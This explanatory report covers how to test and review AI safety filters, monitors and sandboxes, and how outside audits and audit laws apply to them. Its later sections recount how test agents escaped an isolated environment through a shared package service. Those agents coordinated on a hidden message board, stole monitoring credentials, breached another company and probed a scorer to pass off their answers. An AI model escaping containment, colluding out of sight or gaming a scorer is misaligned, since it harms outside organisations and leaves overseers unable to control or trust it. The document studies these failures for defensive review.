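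An attacker can take advantage of either choice. When traffic is at its average of 11.6 messages a second, about nine more a second will overload the filter. If the guardrail fails open, the attacker then has a good chance of sending a harmful message unchecked. If it fails closed, the attacker has shut down the chatbot. Limiting messages per account helps in both cases, though an attacker with many accounts can get round the limit.

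The right choice depends on which failure does more harm. A guardrail that mainly prevents rude replies can reasonably fail open for a few minutes, as long as it logs the unchecked messages and someone runs the filter over them later. One that keeps weapon instructions from the public should fail closed. The company could also switch to a smaller, faster filter when the main one responds too slowly, or have the chatbot give only prepared answers. The smaller filter will probably miss more, so the testers need to measure its detection too. Gaikwad's profiles do not cover failing open or closed, so a company that follows them has to add this part of the test itself.

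If a monitor reads an agent's logs after the agent has acted, overload makes its alerts late, so testers should measure the age of the oldest unread transcript. An alert about deleted backups is much less useful six hours after the deletion.

### Measuring detection in the same test

A detection test on a quiet system might show that the filter catches 95% of harmful messages. During the recall, if the guardrail fails open, the filter checks only about 63% of messages in time. It catches 95% of the harmful messages that it checks, or about 60% of all harmful messages. The company would not learn this from a detection test or a load test alone. Detection could fall further if the software saves time under load by cutting long messages short or skipping a second check.

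To measure the combined effect, the testers mix labelled harmful messages into the simulated traffic and record which ones reach the chatbot. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, as in the example below, a test at 16 messages a second includes about one harmful message a minute, so sending 300 would take more than five hours. In an example Gaikwad gives, attacks make up 5% of the traffic. At that share, sending 300 would take just over six minutes.

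A higher share of attacks can slow the filter down. In Gaikwad's illustrative figures, the filter takes 8 ms to allow an ordinary message but 67 ms to block a message after analysing its meaning. Testers should therefore measure delay with a realistic mix of ordinary messages and attacks, and measure detection in a separate run with extra attacks. The profiles are a better guide for testing a filter than the methodology draft, because they require measurements of detection and false alarms, while the draft uses only harmless messages and leaves accuracy out.

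### Counting false alarms

A filter also has to leave harmless messages alone. Suppose 0.1% of the company's 1,000,000 daily messages are harmful. The filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

- Harmful messages caught: 1,000 × 95% = 950
- Harmful messages missed: 1,000 − 950 = 50
- Harmless messages flagged: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990

The filter flags 10,940 messages a day, and fewer than one in eleven of them is harmful. At two minutes per message, checking them all takes staff about 365 hours a day, which is full-time work for 46 people. If the gateway instead blocks every flagged message without review, the chatbot refuses 9,990 harmless messages a day.

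Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the checking to about 65 hours. The company could do this by raising the score at which the filter blocks a message, but the filter would then probably miss more harmful messages. The company could instead have a slower, more accurate model check only the flagged messages. That model would receive about one message every eight seconds on average, but an attacker could overload it by sending many suspicious messages.

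Published results can hide this problem because test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful messages than real traffic does. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* (Kumar, 2026) reports tests of several services for TrueFoundry, a company that sells access to guardrails. The content-moderation test had 400 messages, 162 of them harmful. OpenAI's moderation service caught 88% of the harmful messages, and 92% of its flags were correct.

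These numbers imply that it wrongly flagged 12 of the 238 harmless messages, or 5%. At the same rates, it would catch 877 of the example's 1,000 harmful messages but wrongly flag about 50,000 harmless ones. The share of correct flags would fall from 92% to under 2%. Ordinary customers' messages may be easier to judge than those in a hand-made test, so the real result might be better. A buyer should still ask for the false-alarm rate, because the share of correct flags depends on how many harmful messages the tester included.

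### What zero misses proves

If testers send 300 harmful messages and the filter catches them all, it could still have a miss rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the test rules out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 1%. With 1,000 harmful messages a day, a 1% miss rate would let about ten through daily.

When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 cases without a miss. The same calculation works for false alarms. If a filter flags none of 200 harmless messages, its false-alarm rate could still be 1.5%, which would mean about 15,000 wrongly flagged messages a day in the example.

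The calculation requires independent cases. If the 300 messages are ten attacks, each in 30 slightly different wordings, the filter may catch all the versions of an attack for the same reason. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only ten cases, and the miss rate could be as high as 26%.

The cases must also be a fair sample of the messages the filter will face, but attackers make the sample unrepresentative by searching for wordings that get past the filter. If 1% of wordings get through, someone who tries 300 different ones has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse or share that wording, and the filter may miss it every time. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of messages therefore doesn't limit how often such an attacker can succeed.

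The company should also pay skilled people to try to get past the filter, changing their approach after each failure. Their report should state how many attempts they made, how long they worked and what they knew about the filter. If they fail, the company learns roughly how much effort the filter can withstand, but it still can't express the risk as a percentage.

### Published measurements

Most people who have tested guardrails had one of their own to promote. One exception is *Testing the Trusted*, an undated case study by the consultancy Fuzzy Labs, which tested open-source security tools for Plexal, an innovation company. Guardrails AI, the package that attackers later used to spread malware, detected 54.55% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety rules. It stopped simple attempts but often missed complex ones. Fuzzy Labs does not report the number of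 attempts, which could have been as few as eleven, since six out of eleven gives the same percentage. Guardrails AI lets developers choose their own checks, so another configuration might do better or worse.

False alarms can be a serious problem too. In *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), a tool called Rebuff wrongly flagged 68% of harmless prompts and took an average of 29 seconds over each one. The baseline, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, was the most accurate system in that test, yet it wrongly flagged 44%. These are old systems, so the results are a poor guide to current ones. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) lists false-alarm rates of 7.2% to 12.4% for a group of larger guard models on XSTest. This test uses harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, so the rates on ordinary traffic should be lower.

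Most published delay figures come from researchers who are introducing a guardrail and measure older ones for comparison, so they have little reason to make the older ones look fast. *BabelSafe* (2026) and *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) both include such comparisons. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) compares its own guardrail, ARBITER, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, with a baseline that does not.

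Companies also publish figures for their own products. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber built for its customer-service agents and first ran in shadow mode. On Uber's own test set, the system approved 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked, compared with 25% for a general-purpose guardrail. *Protect* (2025) gives the developer's own figures for a guardrail that handles text and images.

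| Guardrail | Delay | Hardware or conditions, and test set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 9 ms average | One H100 GPU, WildGuardMix prompts | *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* |
| DuoGuard 1.5B | 21 ms average | One A100 GPU, seven multilingual test sets | *BabelSafe* |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 53 ms average | Same | *BabelSafe* |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 111 ms average | Same | *BabelSafe* |
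| Baseline without reasoning | 67 ms average | One H100 GPU, 500 WildGuardMix prompts | *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* |
| ARBITER | 664 ms average | Same | Same; developer's figure |
| Azure Content Safety | 52 ms | 50 parallel requests, 400 hand-picked messages | Kumar; vendor's figure |
| OpenAI moderation | 192 ms | Same | Kumar; vendor's figure |
| Persona Guardrail | 19–25 ms median, 77–104 ms 99th percentile | 5 to 50 requests a second | Pal and colleagues; developer's figure |
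| Protect | 65 ms median for text | Developer's own serving setup | *Protect*; developer's figure |

The measuring setup can change a result enormously, so the rows are not a ranking. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* gives 26 to 36 ms for the guardrail GuardReasoner, a figure taken from another paper. *REALGUARD* (2026) gives 792 ms for the largest version, more than twenty times as long. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) points out that a fair comparison needs identical hardware, batch sizes and settings.

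Few of these delays include time spent in a queue. *GLiGuard* (2026), which is typical, measured delay by sending one message at a time to a single GPU, and throughput by sending batches of up to 16. It did not simulate customer requests arriving at random. Uber's figures are more useful for planning because they cover a range of request rates. The 99th-percentile delay was close to Uber's target of 100 ms and slightly exceeded it at its highest.

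A buyer can still use the delay measured on an idle machine to rule out a filter that is too slow. A filter that takes 53 ms and checks one message at a time can handle about 19 a second, which is close to the capacity in the queue example. At 111 ms it can handle only nine, which is less than the company's average traffic, so the queue on one GPU would keep growing. ARBITER handled 1.5 prompts a second, so the company would need eight such GPUs for its average traffic and eleven for the evening peak, with almost nothing to spare. Checking messages in batches could considerably reduce the number of GPUs needed, and the company can measure by how much by running the load test on the hardware it plans to use.

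## Reviewing the design, failure handling and isolation

Load and detection tests show the company how the guardrail behaves under strain, but it may still not know who will respond when verdicts are delayed at night, or whether that person has permission to act. An engineering review covers these questions and how the parts of the system depend on each other.

### Questions a code audit leaves open

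Reviewers can draw a diagram of the guardrail's parts and cross them out one at a time, looking for any single failure that would disable the protection. A failure of the filter model would do so if the gateway fails open, meaning that it lets traffic through unchecked when the filter is down. An expired security certificate or an unpaid bill from the filter's supplier could also disable the protection. The code may be correct in all these cases, so an auditor who only reads the code could miss them.

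Two safeguards may also share a dependency. Suppose the company buys a second filter so that one still works when the other is down, and each is down 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would be down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if both need the same login service, and its outages cause half of each filter's downtime, both are down together about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. The second filter then only halves the time without protection, although the company expected it to cut that time by 99%.

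Reviewers should ask for the name of the person who receives each alert, then trigger one outside working hours and see who responds. They also need to know what that person may switch off without asking. If the on-call engineer has to wake a manager before taking an unfiltered chatbot offline, it stays online until the manager answers. A written default helps, such as stopping the service if nobody can explain the alert within 30 minutes. Without one, an engineer has good reason to wait, because stopping a public chatbot by mistake is expensive and highly visible.

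Reviewers can test how staff undo a bad update, such as the rule file with NaN, by asking an engineer to restore the previous file on a copy of the service and timing how long it takes. They should also check whether the repair relies on the part that broke. If staff can only send the old file through the update channel, a fault in that channel leaves the bad rules in force. It is safer for each filter server to keep its own copy of the last working file.

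Someone other than the author must also be able to run the service. Reviewers can give the runbook (the written operating instructions) to an engineer from another team and watch her use it to restart a copy of the filter. Anything she has to ask the author about is missing from the runbook.

### The production readiness review

A production readiness review checks whether a service is fit for continuous use before new people take responsibility for running it. The practice comes from Google, where site reliability engineers run software that other teams wrote. *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes the review as these engineers' usual first step, in which they identify what a service needs to be reliable. An engineer writing for USENIX, a computing association, says such reviews typically cover observability (whether staff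 can see what the system is doing), reliability, incident handling, scalability, security and disaster recovery.

Few companies can afford a separate reliability team. At Grafana Labs (2021), which makes monitoring software, engineers from different product teams take turns on call for several products, and the company built its own version of the review to suit this arrangement. Engineers who may have to get up at night for someone else's product have a strong reason to find its faults beforehand. Outside reviewers lack this reason, so the guardrail company could have a member of the future on-call team join them and sign the result.

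These reviews were developed for ordinary services, where the main concern is an outage. Reviewers of safety software need to ask about the service and its safety check separately. On disaster recovery, for example, they would ask how soon a chatbot would be back after an outage, and whether it could come back before its safety filter did.

Google's chapter also suggests a possibly better alternative, in which reliability engineers provide a platform of approved infrastructure and product teams build on it. This keeps teams from solving the same problems repeatedly, but a flaw in the platform affects every system built on it.

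### Failure mode analysis

Failure mode analysis identifies how a system can break. According to Microsoft's *Failure mode analysis for Azure applications*, engineers list every component, including outside services such as login providers, then list the ways each can fail and rate each failure. They record read and write failures separately because the effects and remedies differ. Microsoft advises doing this at the design stage, when engineers can still build in ways to recover. In a newer guide, Microsoft has engineers work out how far each failure spreads, and warns that failures happen however many layers of protection a system has.

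The result can be a table with one row per failure. Here are four rows for the guardrail service:

| Part | How it fails | Effect | How staff notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | It runs out of memory and stops answering | If the gateway fails open, every message reaches the chatbot unchecked | The logs contain fewer verdicts than the chatbot has received messages |
| Rule file | An update contains an empty blocking score | The filter keeps scoring messages, but the gateway blocks none of them and the logs look normal | A harmful test message, which a program sends every minute, reaches the chatbot |
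| Logs | The disk fills up | Filtering continues, but nobody can show that it did, and alarms that read the logs go quiet | A program on another server raises an alarm if no entry arrives for two minutes |
| Administrator panel | The company's login service goes down | Messages are unaffected at first, but staff cannot correct a bad rule | An automatic login, which runs every five minutes, fails |

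The last column deserves the most attention. At 1,000,000 messages a day, a filter that stops for one minute lets about 700 through unchecked. If nobody notices for five days, as happened with the unfiltered component in Wu's system, the total is 5,000,000. If one message in a thousand is harmful, that includes about 5,000 harmful messages. A cheap alarm may therefore prevent more harm than expensive work to make the filter fail less often.

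Reviewers should also consider how failures in different rows could combine. The alarm for a stopped filter counts verdicts in the logs, so it may stop working when the log disk fills up. Each failure looks manageable alone, but if the filter stopped while the disk was full, the chatbot could be left unprotected without anyone knowing. The company could have the gateway keep its own count of verdicts and report it without going through the logs.

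The method works best for accidents that happen one at a time, but attackers and some AI agents deliberately combine weaknesses. Reviewers can partly compensate by adding a row for each part that covers what happens if the part works correctly but someone uses it for a purpose its designers did not intend. Such a row would have been very useful for one shared service at OpenAI.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

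In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so the account of its earlier decisions rests largely on OpenAI's word.

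The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, to measure what the models could do. Each agent worked in its own container, a packaged environment separate from the others, with no direct internet access.

Some workloads still needed software packages. OpenAI supplied them through an internal package service, a copy of the commercial product Artifactory, so that containers did not have to contact public package indexes. Many workloads shared a credential for this service that let an agent leave notes other agents could read, and in May agents started using the service as a message board. This did not require a security flaw. The containers were separate from each other except that they all connected to the package service, which could also reach the internet.

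| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet through the package service. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw internet access that OpenAI did not allow. | OpenAI describes no halt. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board. | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run. |
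| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the package service unavailable. Responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions. |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again. | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not know. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity. | Responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later. |
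| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in. | It informed Hugging Face and blocked new ExploitGym runs. |

Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI states that during the repairs of 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that it existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. These leaders seem to have approved or allowed a restart without knowing that the agents had been sharing what they learned.

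The on-call staff were also in a difficult position on 27 June, because a test of hacking ability sets off security alarms when it works as intended, which makes it easy to dismiss an alarm that should stop the test. Staff need a rule for telling expected alarms from those that should stop the test, such as stopping any run in which an agent contacts a system outside its task.

An incident at AISI shows that a faster response is possible. OpenAI reports that AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, in an evaluation that had begun three days earlier. AISI stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. Its job was easier than OpenAI's because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and they had probably done much less damage by then.

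The safeguards at OpenAI also shared a dependency. On 19 July, agents broke into one store and read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. That tool was supposed to detect break-ins. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the credentials to interfere with the monitoring. It now recommends several independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation.

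### The unsolved tasks

The test itself also had a design fault. In all of OpenAI's attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks were far more likely to come up than the other 700:

(93% / 198) / (7% / 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

ExploitGym had already suggested that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI concluded that the difficult tasks were a significant reason agents probed their surroundings. The trouble in May began in a similar way, when agents in training needed files they had no permitted way to get.

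METR and Redwood give a different reason for the attack on Hugging Face. They told Forlini that the agents could already generate an answer to any task within hours of finding each other on the message board, and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could pass off their answers as legitimately obtained. Both explanations can be right, since the unsolved tasks may have led agents to the message board and their interest in the scorer may then have led them to Hugging Face.

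A reviewer of an evaluation should therefore look at the tasks as well as the sandbox. A test of the most capable models needs some tasks that no model has solved in order to measure further progress. OpenAI's mistake was to give agents a lot of time for these tasks without knowing which ones had a solution. Reviewers can ask the test's developers for a worked solution to each task, using only the tools in the container. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle before they run it.

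### What an earlier review could have caught

Reviewers in April would have had the diagram, the credential settings and the on-call instructions. They could have seen from the diagram that every supposedly isolated container connected to a service with a route to the internet, an arrangement SRLabs also describes in its advice on scoping. The settings showed that many workloads shared a credential, and a short experiment would have shown that one container could leave a message for another.

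They could also have asked the on-call staff who was allowed to stop an evaluation, and how. In April the staff probably would not have had a good answer, since OpenAI's plans after the incident included clarifying who decides to pause activity and building a tool to halt evaluations by type.

The reviewers could not reasonably have found the security flaws in Artifactory that let agents take control of it and reach the internet, because the flaws were previously unknown. They would also have had little reason to expect hundreds of agents to organise themselves. OpenAI writes that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". An internal package service is a sensible precaution against ordinary risks, so a reviewer might well have approved it, or rated the shared credential as a minor problem.

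This defence is fair for the original design, but it gets weaker with each warning. By late May, staff had seen agents reach the internet when they should not have. By 5 July, responders knew that someone had gained administrator control of the package service. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Fixing the most visible problem would probably not have been enough either. During the repairs in July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes, but agents reached the internet again through a different flaw within about a day of the restart. Reviewers would have done better to recommend a second barrier that did not depend on Artifactory, such as a firewall that let the package service contact only approved package indexes. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's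 direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service. A barrier around that service might have stopped it, though agents might also have misused an approved index.

Clear authority to stop the run would probably have made the most difference. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. If the on-call staff had stopped the run and nobody had restarted it until someone could explain the message board, Hugging Face would probably have been safe. Such a rule is useful even if nobody predicts the flaw that agents will use.

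### One test environment, several laboratories

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. All three happened in or around Irregular's test environments.

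These models could get out without exploiting an unknown flaw because their environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. It blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had noticed the connection. In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and a model attacked the real company in four separate runs. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

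Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the supplier's account. Attackers use the internet, so Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic tests. Its engineers usually check that a fictional company name does not belong to anyone, but they missed this little-known site. Customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for checking. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup and assumptions, and it recommends rechecking names before every run because people keep registering new ones.

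A simple check would have caught the open connection. Before each run, a program inside the environment tries to open an outside web page, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. The same check would have given OpenAI false reassurance, because direct connections from its containers were blocked but they could still reach the internet through the package service. OpenAI needed someone to question the design, beyond testing a setting as Irregular's customers needed to do.

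Reading a sample of the records afterwards was much less likely to reveal the incidents. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who read 300 transcripts at random would have had at most a 3% chance of seeing one. The records also contained many attacks that the models had been told to carry out.

Anthropic's large search missed an incident because the AI agents it used to gather the relevant transcripts overlooked a set that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The answer to Representative Casar's question about whether there had been others was therefore yes. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan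 flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is better evidence than the first search, but one of Anthropic's experiments is a reason for caution. It tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the three July incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The model and the monitor were supposed to be separate safeguards, but the same mistaken account of the situation made both fail. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours.

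### Why separate reviews miss a shared supplier

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular blamed one scenario, but each of Anthropic's three July incidents came from a different scenario, so the open connection evidently affected more than one.

Suppose three laboratories each pay for six person-weeks of review. Each review covers only the laboratory's own systems and accepts the supplier's statement that the supplier's environment is isolated. In eighteen person-weeks of work, nobody checks the supplier's network settings. All three clean reports therefore depend on the same untested statement, even though they look like independent confirmation.

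Separate customers are also poorly placed to notice a rare fault, because each sees only its own runs and most of those will be normal. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later and mentioned related incidents at other laboratories. OpenAI learned of the problem because Anthropic, another customer, had searched its records. The notification term that SC Media proposes would require such warnings.

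The laboratories could instead pay jointly for one thorough review of the supplier and share the report. This would cost each of them less, and a single repair would protect them all. But any flaw the reviewers missed would affect every customer. The reviewers would also miss a misunderstanding about one customer's test, because the instructions to the model and the network settings may be in documents held by different companies.

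Each customer should therefore still have someone compare the two documents and run the connection test before its own evaluations begin. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, which was how the environment was configured. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs.

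## Why prototypes are deployed without outside review

No law or custom requires most teams to get an outside review before other people rely on their software. The best evidence of how often teams deploy without one comes from open-source AI tools, because anyone can inspect the code and see how its developers work.

### How common the gap is

In late 2024 and early 2025, Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, reviewed 25 open-source AI projects. They worked with OSTIF and with Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security. They chose projects that were popular, active on the code-sharing site GitHub and relevant to building AI software, and did not consult the maintainers (the people who look after the code) beforehand. They found that:

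- 19 projects ran no automated scans of their code for security flaws, and only one scanned every change.
- 16 had no security policy, so someone who found a flaw had no instructions for reporting it privately.
- 20 depended on packages with known vulnerabilities, and five of these had at least 100 such packages.
- None consistently had two maintainers approve each change.
- None used checksums or signatures to verify data from outside sources.

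The number of vulnerable packages somewhat overstates the danger, because in a few projects most of them appeared only in example code.

The reviewers also spent four hours reading each project's code, or 100 hours in all, and found ten vulnerabilities specific to AI. One application combined several messages into a single prompt for a language model, with markers to show which ones were system instructions. It did not remove these markers from what users typed, so a user could add one and pass off a message as a system instruction. A monitor that pastes an agent's transcript into a prompt could easily have the same flaw.

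Thirteen of the projects had published vulnerabilities in the previous two years. Korczynski and Korczynski looked for signs of earlier security work on the other twelve and found none. A project with no known vulnerabilities may therefore be one that nobody has examined, which matters when comparing guardrail packages.

These figures are only indirect evidence about safety software, because most of the projects were general tools for training models, running them or building applications. One was an evaluation tool, and none was a guardrail, monitor or sandbox. A little-known safety prototype probably gets less scrutiny than a tool with tens of thousands of followers, but people who build safety software may be more careful.

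Recent evidence is incomplete. OSTIF published 24 audits in 2025, and Alpha-Omega announced in October 2026 that an audit of vLLM, a program for running language models, was complete. More projects are evidently getting audits, but these announcements don't include the number that go without. Nobody seems to have published that number for guardrails, monitors and sandboxes.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published risk policies of twelve large AI developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, who would be likely to call for outside review. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than its policy promises.

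### Money, time and the pace of change

Open-source maintainers often lack the money for security work. The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants to help them, and Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the donors. Alpha-Omega's co-founder, Michael Winser, hopes to bring AI security assistance to "hundreds of thousands of projects". Divided among 100,000 projects, the grants come to $125 per project, which would probably not pay a specialist for a day, so most of these projects will have to rely on automated help.

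Published prices and waiting times for audits are hard to find. A team can roughly estimate the price by multiplying the person-weeks by a weekly rate. At an invented rate of $15,000, the guardrail company's six person-weeks would cost $90,000, and a review as short as the safetensors one would cost $30,000. A buyer should ask several firms for both a price and a start date, since a cheap firm may be too busy to start before launch.

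A review also takes much longer than the time paid for. The safetensors review, for example, took seven weeks. A shortage of reviewers could add to the wait, but Brundage and colleagues are concerned about a shortage of auditors for whole AI developers, and firms that audit code may have more capacity.

Cost can't explain all the gaps in the 25 projects. Good open-source scanners are free, and a basic security policy can be a short text file. Eight of the projects belong to Hugging Face, which had the money to hire Trail of Bits to audit Gradio. Only six of the 25 projects used a scanner, so at least two of Hugging Face's did not. These teams seem more likely to have lacked time or given security a low priority.

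Maintainers' time has become scarcer. According to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports*, maintainers now receive an unprecedented number of security reports, many from automated systems. Mark Ryland of Amazon Web Services, one of the donors, said many are of very low quality and that maintainers can't keep up with them. An audit adds to this work because someone has to understand each finding and fix the problem. A team with one part-time maintainer might reasonably doubt that it could act on an audit's findings. Paying that person for two extra weeks of repairs could do more good than extending the audit by two weeks.

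A team that changes its prototype every day may also see little use in an audit, since the review would describe an outdated version. Many of the 25 projects had gained tens of thousands of followers within a few months, and Korczynski and Korczynski concluded that rapid development had made their engineering less secure. Rapid change is a good reason to audit some parts in less depth than others. In the guardrail example, staff change the rule files every week, but the code that handles late verdicts may stay the same for a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep assessments for whatever changes slowly and automated monitoring for whatever changes fast.

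Large developers have money and staff but also compete to release products. Stelling and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries use independent oversight to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Most of the twelve AI companies' policies did not provide for a dedicated executive risk officer. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. Even if true, the allegation wouldn't establish that OpenAI skipped any particular review because of commercial pressure.

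### Plausible causes with little evidence

Some other explanations fit the way prototypes spread, but nobody seems to have tested them properly.

Researchers may advance their careers more by publishing new papers than by maintaining software. A researcher who invents a way of monitoring agents can publish it and use the paper to get a better job. Keeping the program running for another two years is unlikely to produce a second paper, so she has a reason to move on while other people still depend on it. Someone could test this explanation by checking how many researchers were still repairing their safety tools a year after publication.

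Gradual adoption may matter even more. Suppose one team uses the researcher's monitoring script in January, four teams use it in March and thirty in July. Nobody decided to launch it, so there was no deadline for a review, and each new team may assume that the earlier ones checked it. A company can create a deadline with a rule, for instance that a tool needs a review before a third team relies on it or before it receives a production credential.

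People may also believe that internal tools need less protection. This is partly true, since the public can't usually reach them, but a monitor or a sandbox mainly has to guard against the agent, which is already inside. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can cause harm without reaching the public. The escape through OpenAI's internal package service supports their argument, but it isn't evidence that anyone skipped a review because the service was internal.

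### What the rules require

A legal requirement could make teams get a review despite these obstacles, but none of the rules described below requires an outsider to audit the code of a particular safety tool. The main rules on AI audits apply mostly to the largest developers or to the auditors themselves.

| Rule | Applies to | Outside check | Audit of a particular safety tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
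| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most capable models | Yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 | Only if the developer's own policy promises one |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and auditors who want official recognition | None required | No |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | None required; sets standards for those who offer audits | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of those models | Developers that sign the code of practice send their risk policies to the EU AI Office | Not as a separate requirement |
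| White House accord | Six companies that signed voluntarily | Outside assessment of controls, monitoring and detection | No set method, so the company and its assessor decide |

Illinois has the strictest of these rules. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the state's act as the only US AI law that requires a third-party audit. A draft federal bill would also require audits, by government-licensed organisations. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), sees a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois's audit requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

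The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects the auditor's independence in ways that a buyer could copy. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

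The yearly Illinois audit checks whether the developer has published a policy on catastrophic risk, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, and whether it follows that policy. The policy must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess its safeguards. If a developer promises an outside code audit of every filter, the auditor has to check that these audits took place, but if it promises only to "consider" them, the auditor has very little to check. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used wording like "consider" for important actions, so the value of the Illinois audit will depend heavily on how specific the policies become.

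The law also requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model. Giving a model to third parties mainly for research, development or evaluation does not count as deployment. Platforms where contractors rate a model's answers, like those where Anthropic's classifiers were off, could therefore fall outside that requirement. The policy must still cover risks from internal use.

California's two laws, both signed in September 2026, deal with the supply of auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising independent verification organisations. The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the system voluntary, and under the enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) nobody has to undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI. Companies still have an incentive to be audited, because a court may treat an audit to a recognised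 standard as relevant, though not conclusive, when someone sues over harm.

According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells a "covered AI audit" in California will have to register from January 2029. Registered auditors cannot negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls necessary for compliance with state law, so a security firm that reads a guardrail's code may not need to register. A buyer who wants a registered auditor would need to check whether the planned work fits that definition.

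Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice and supplying a risk policy that meets its criteria. This process concerns how the developer manages risk as a whole. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, so a company whose filter is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, should check whether the product's assessment covers the filter.

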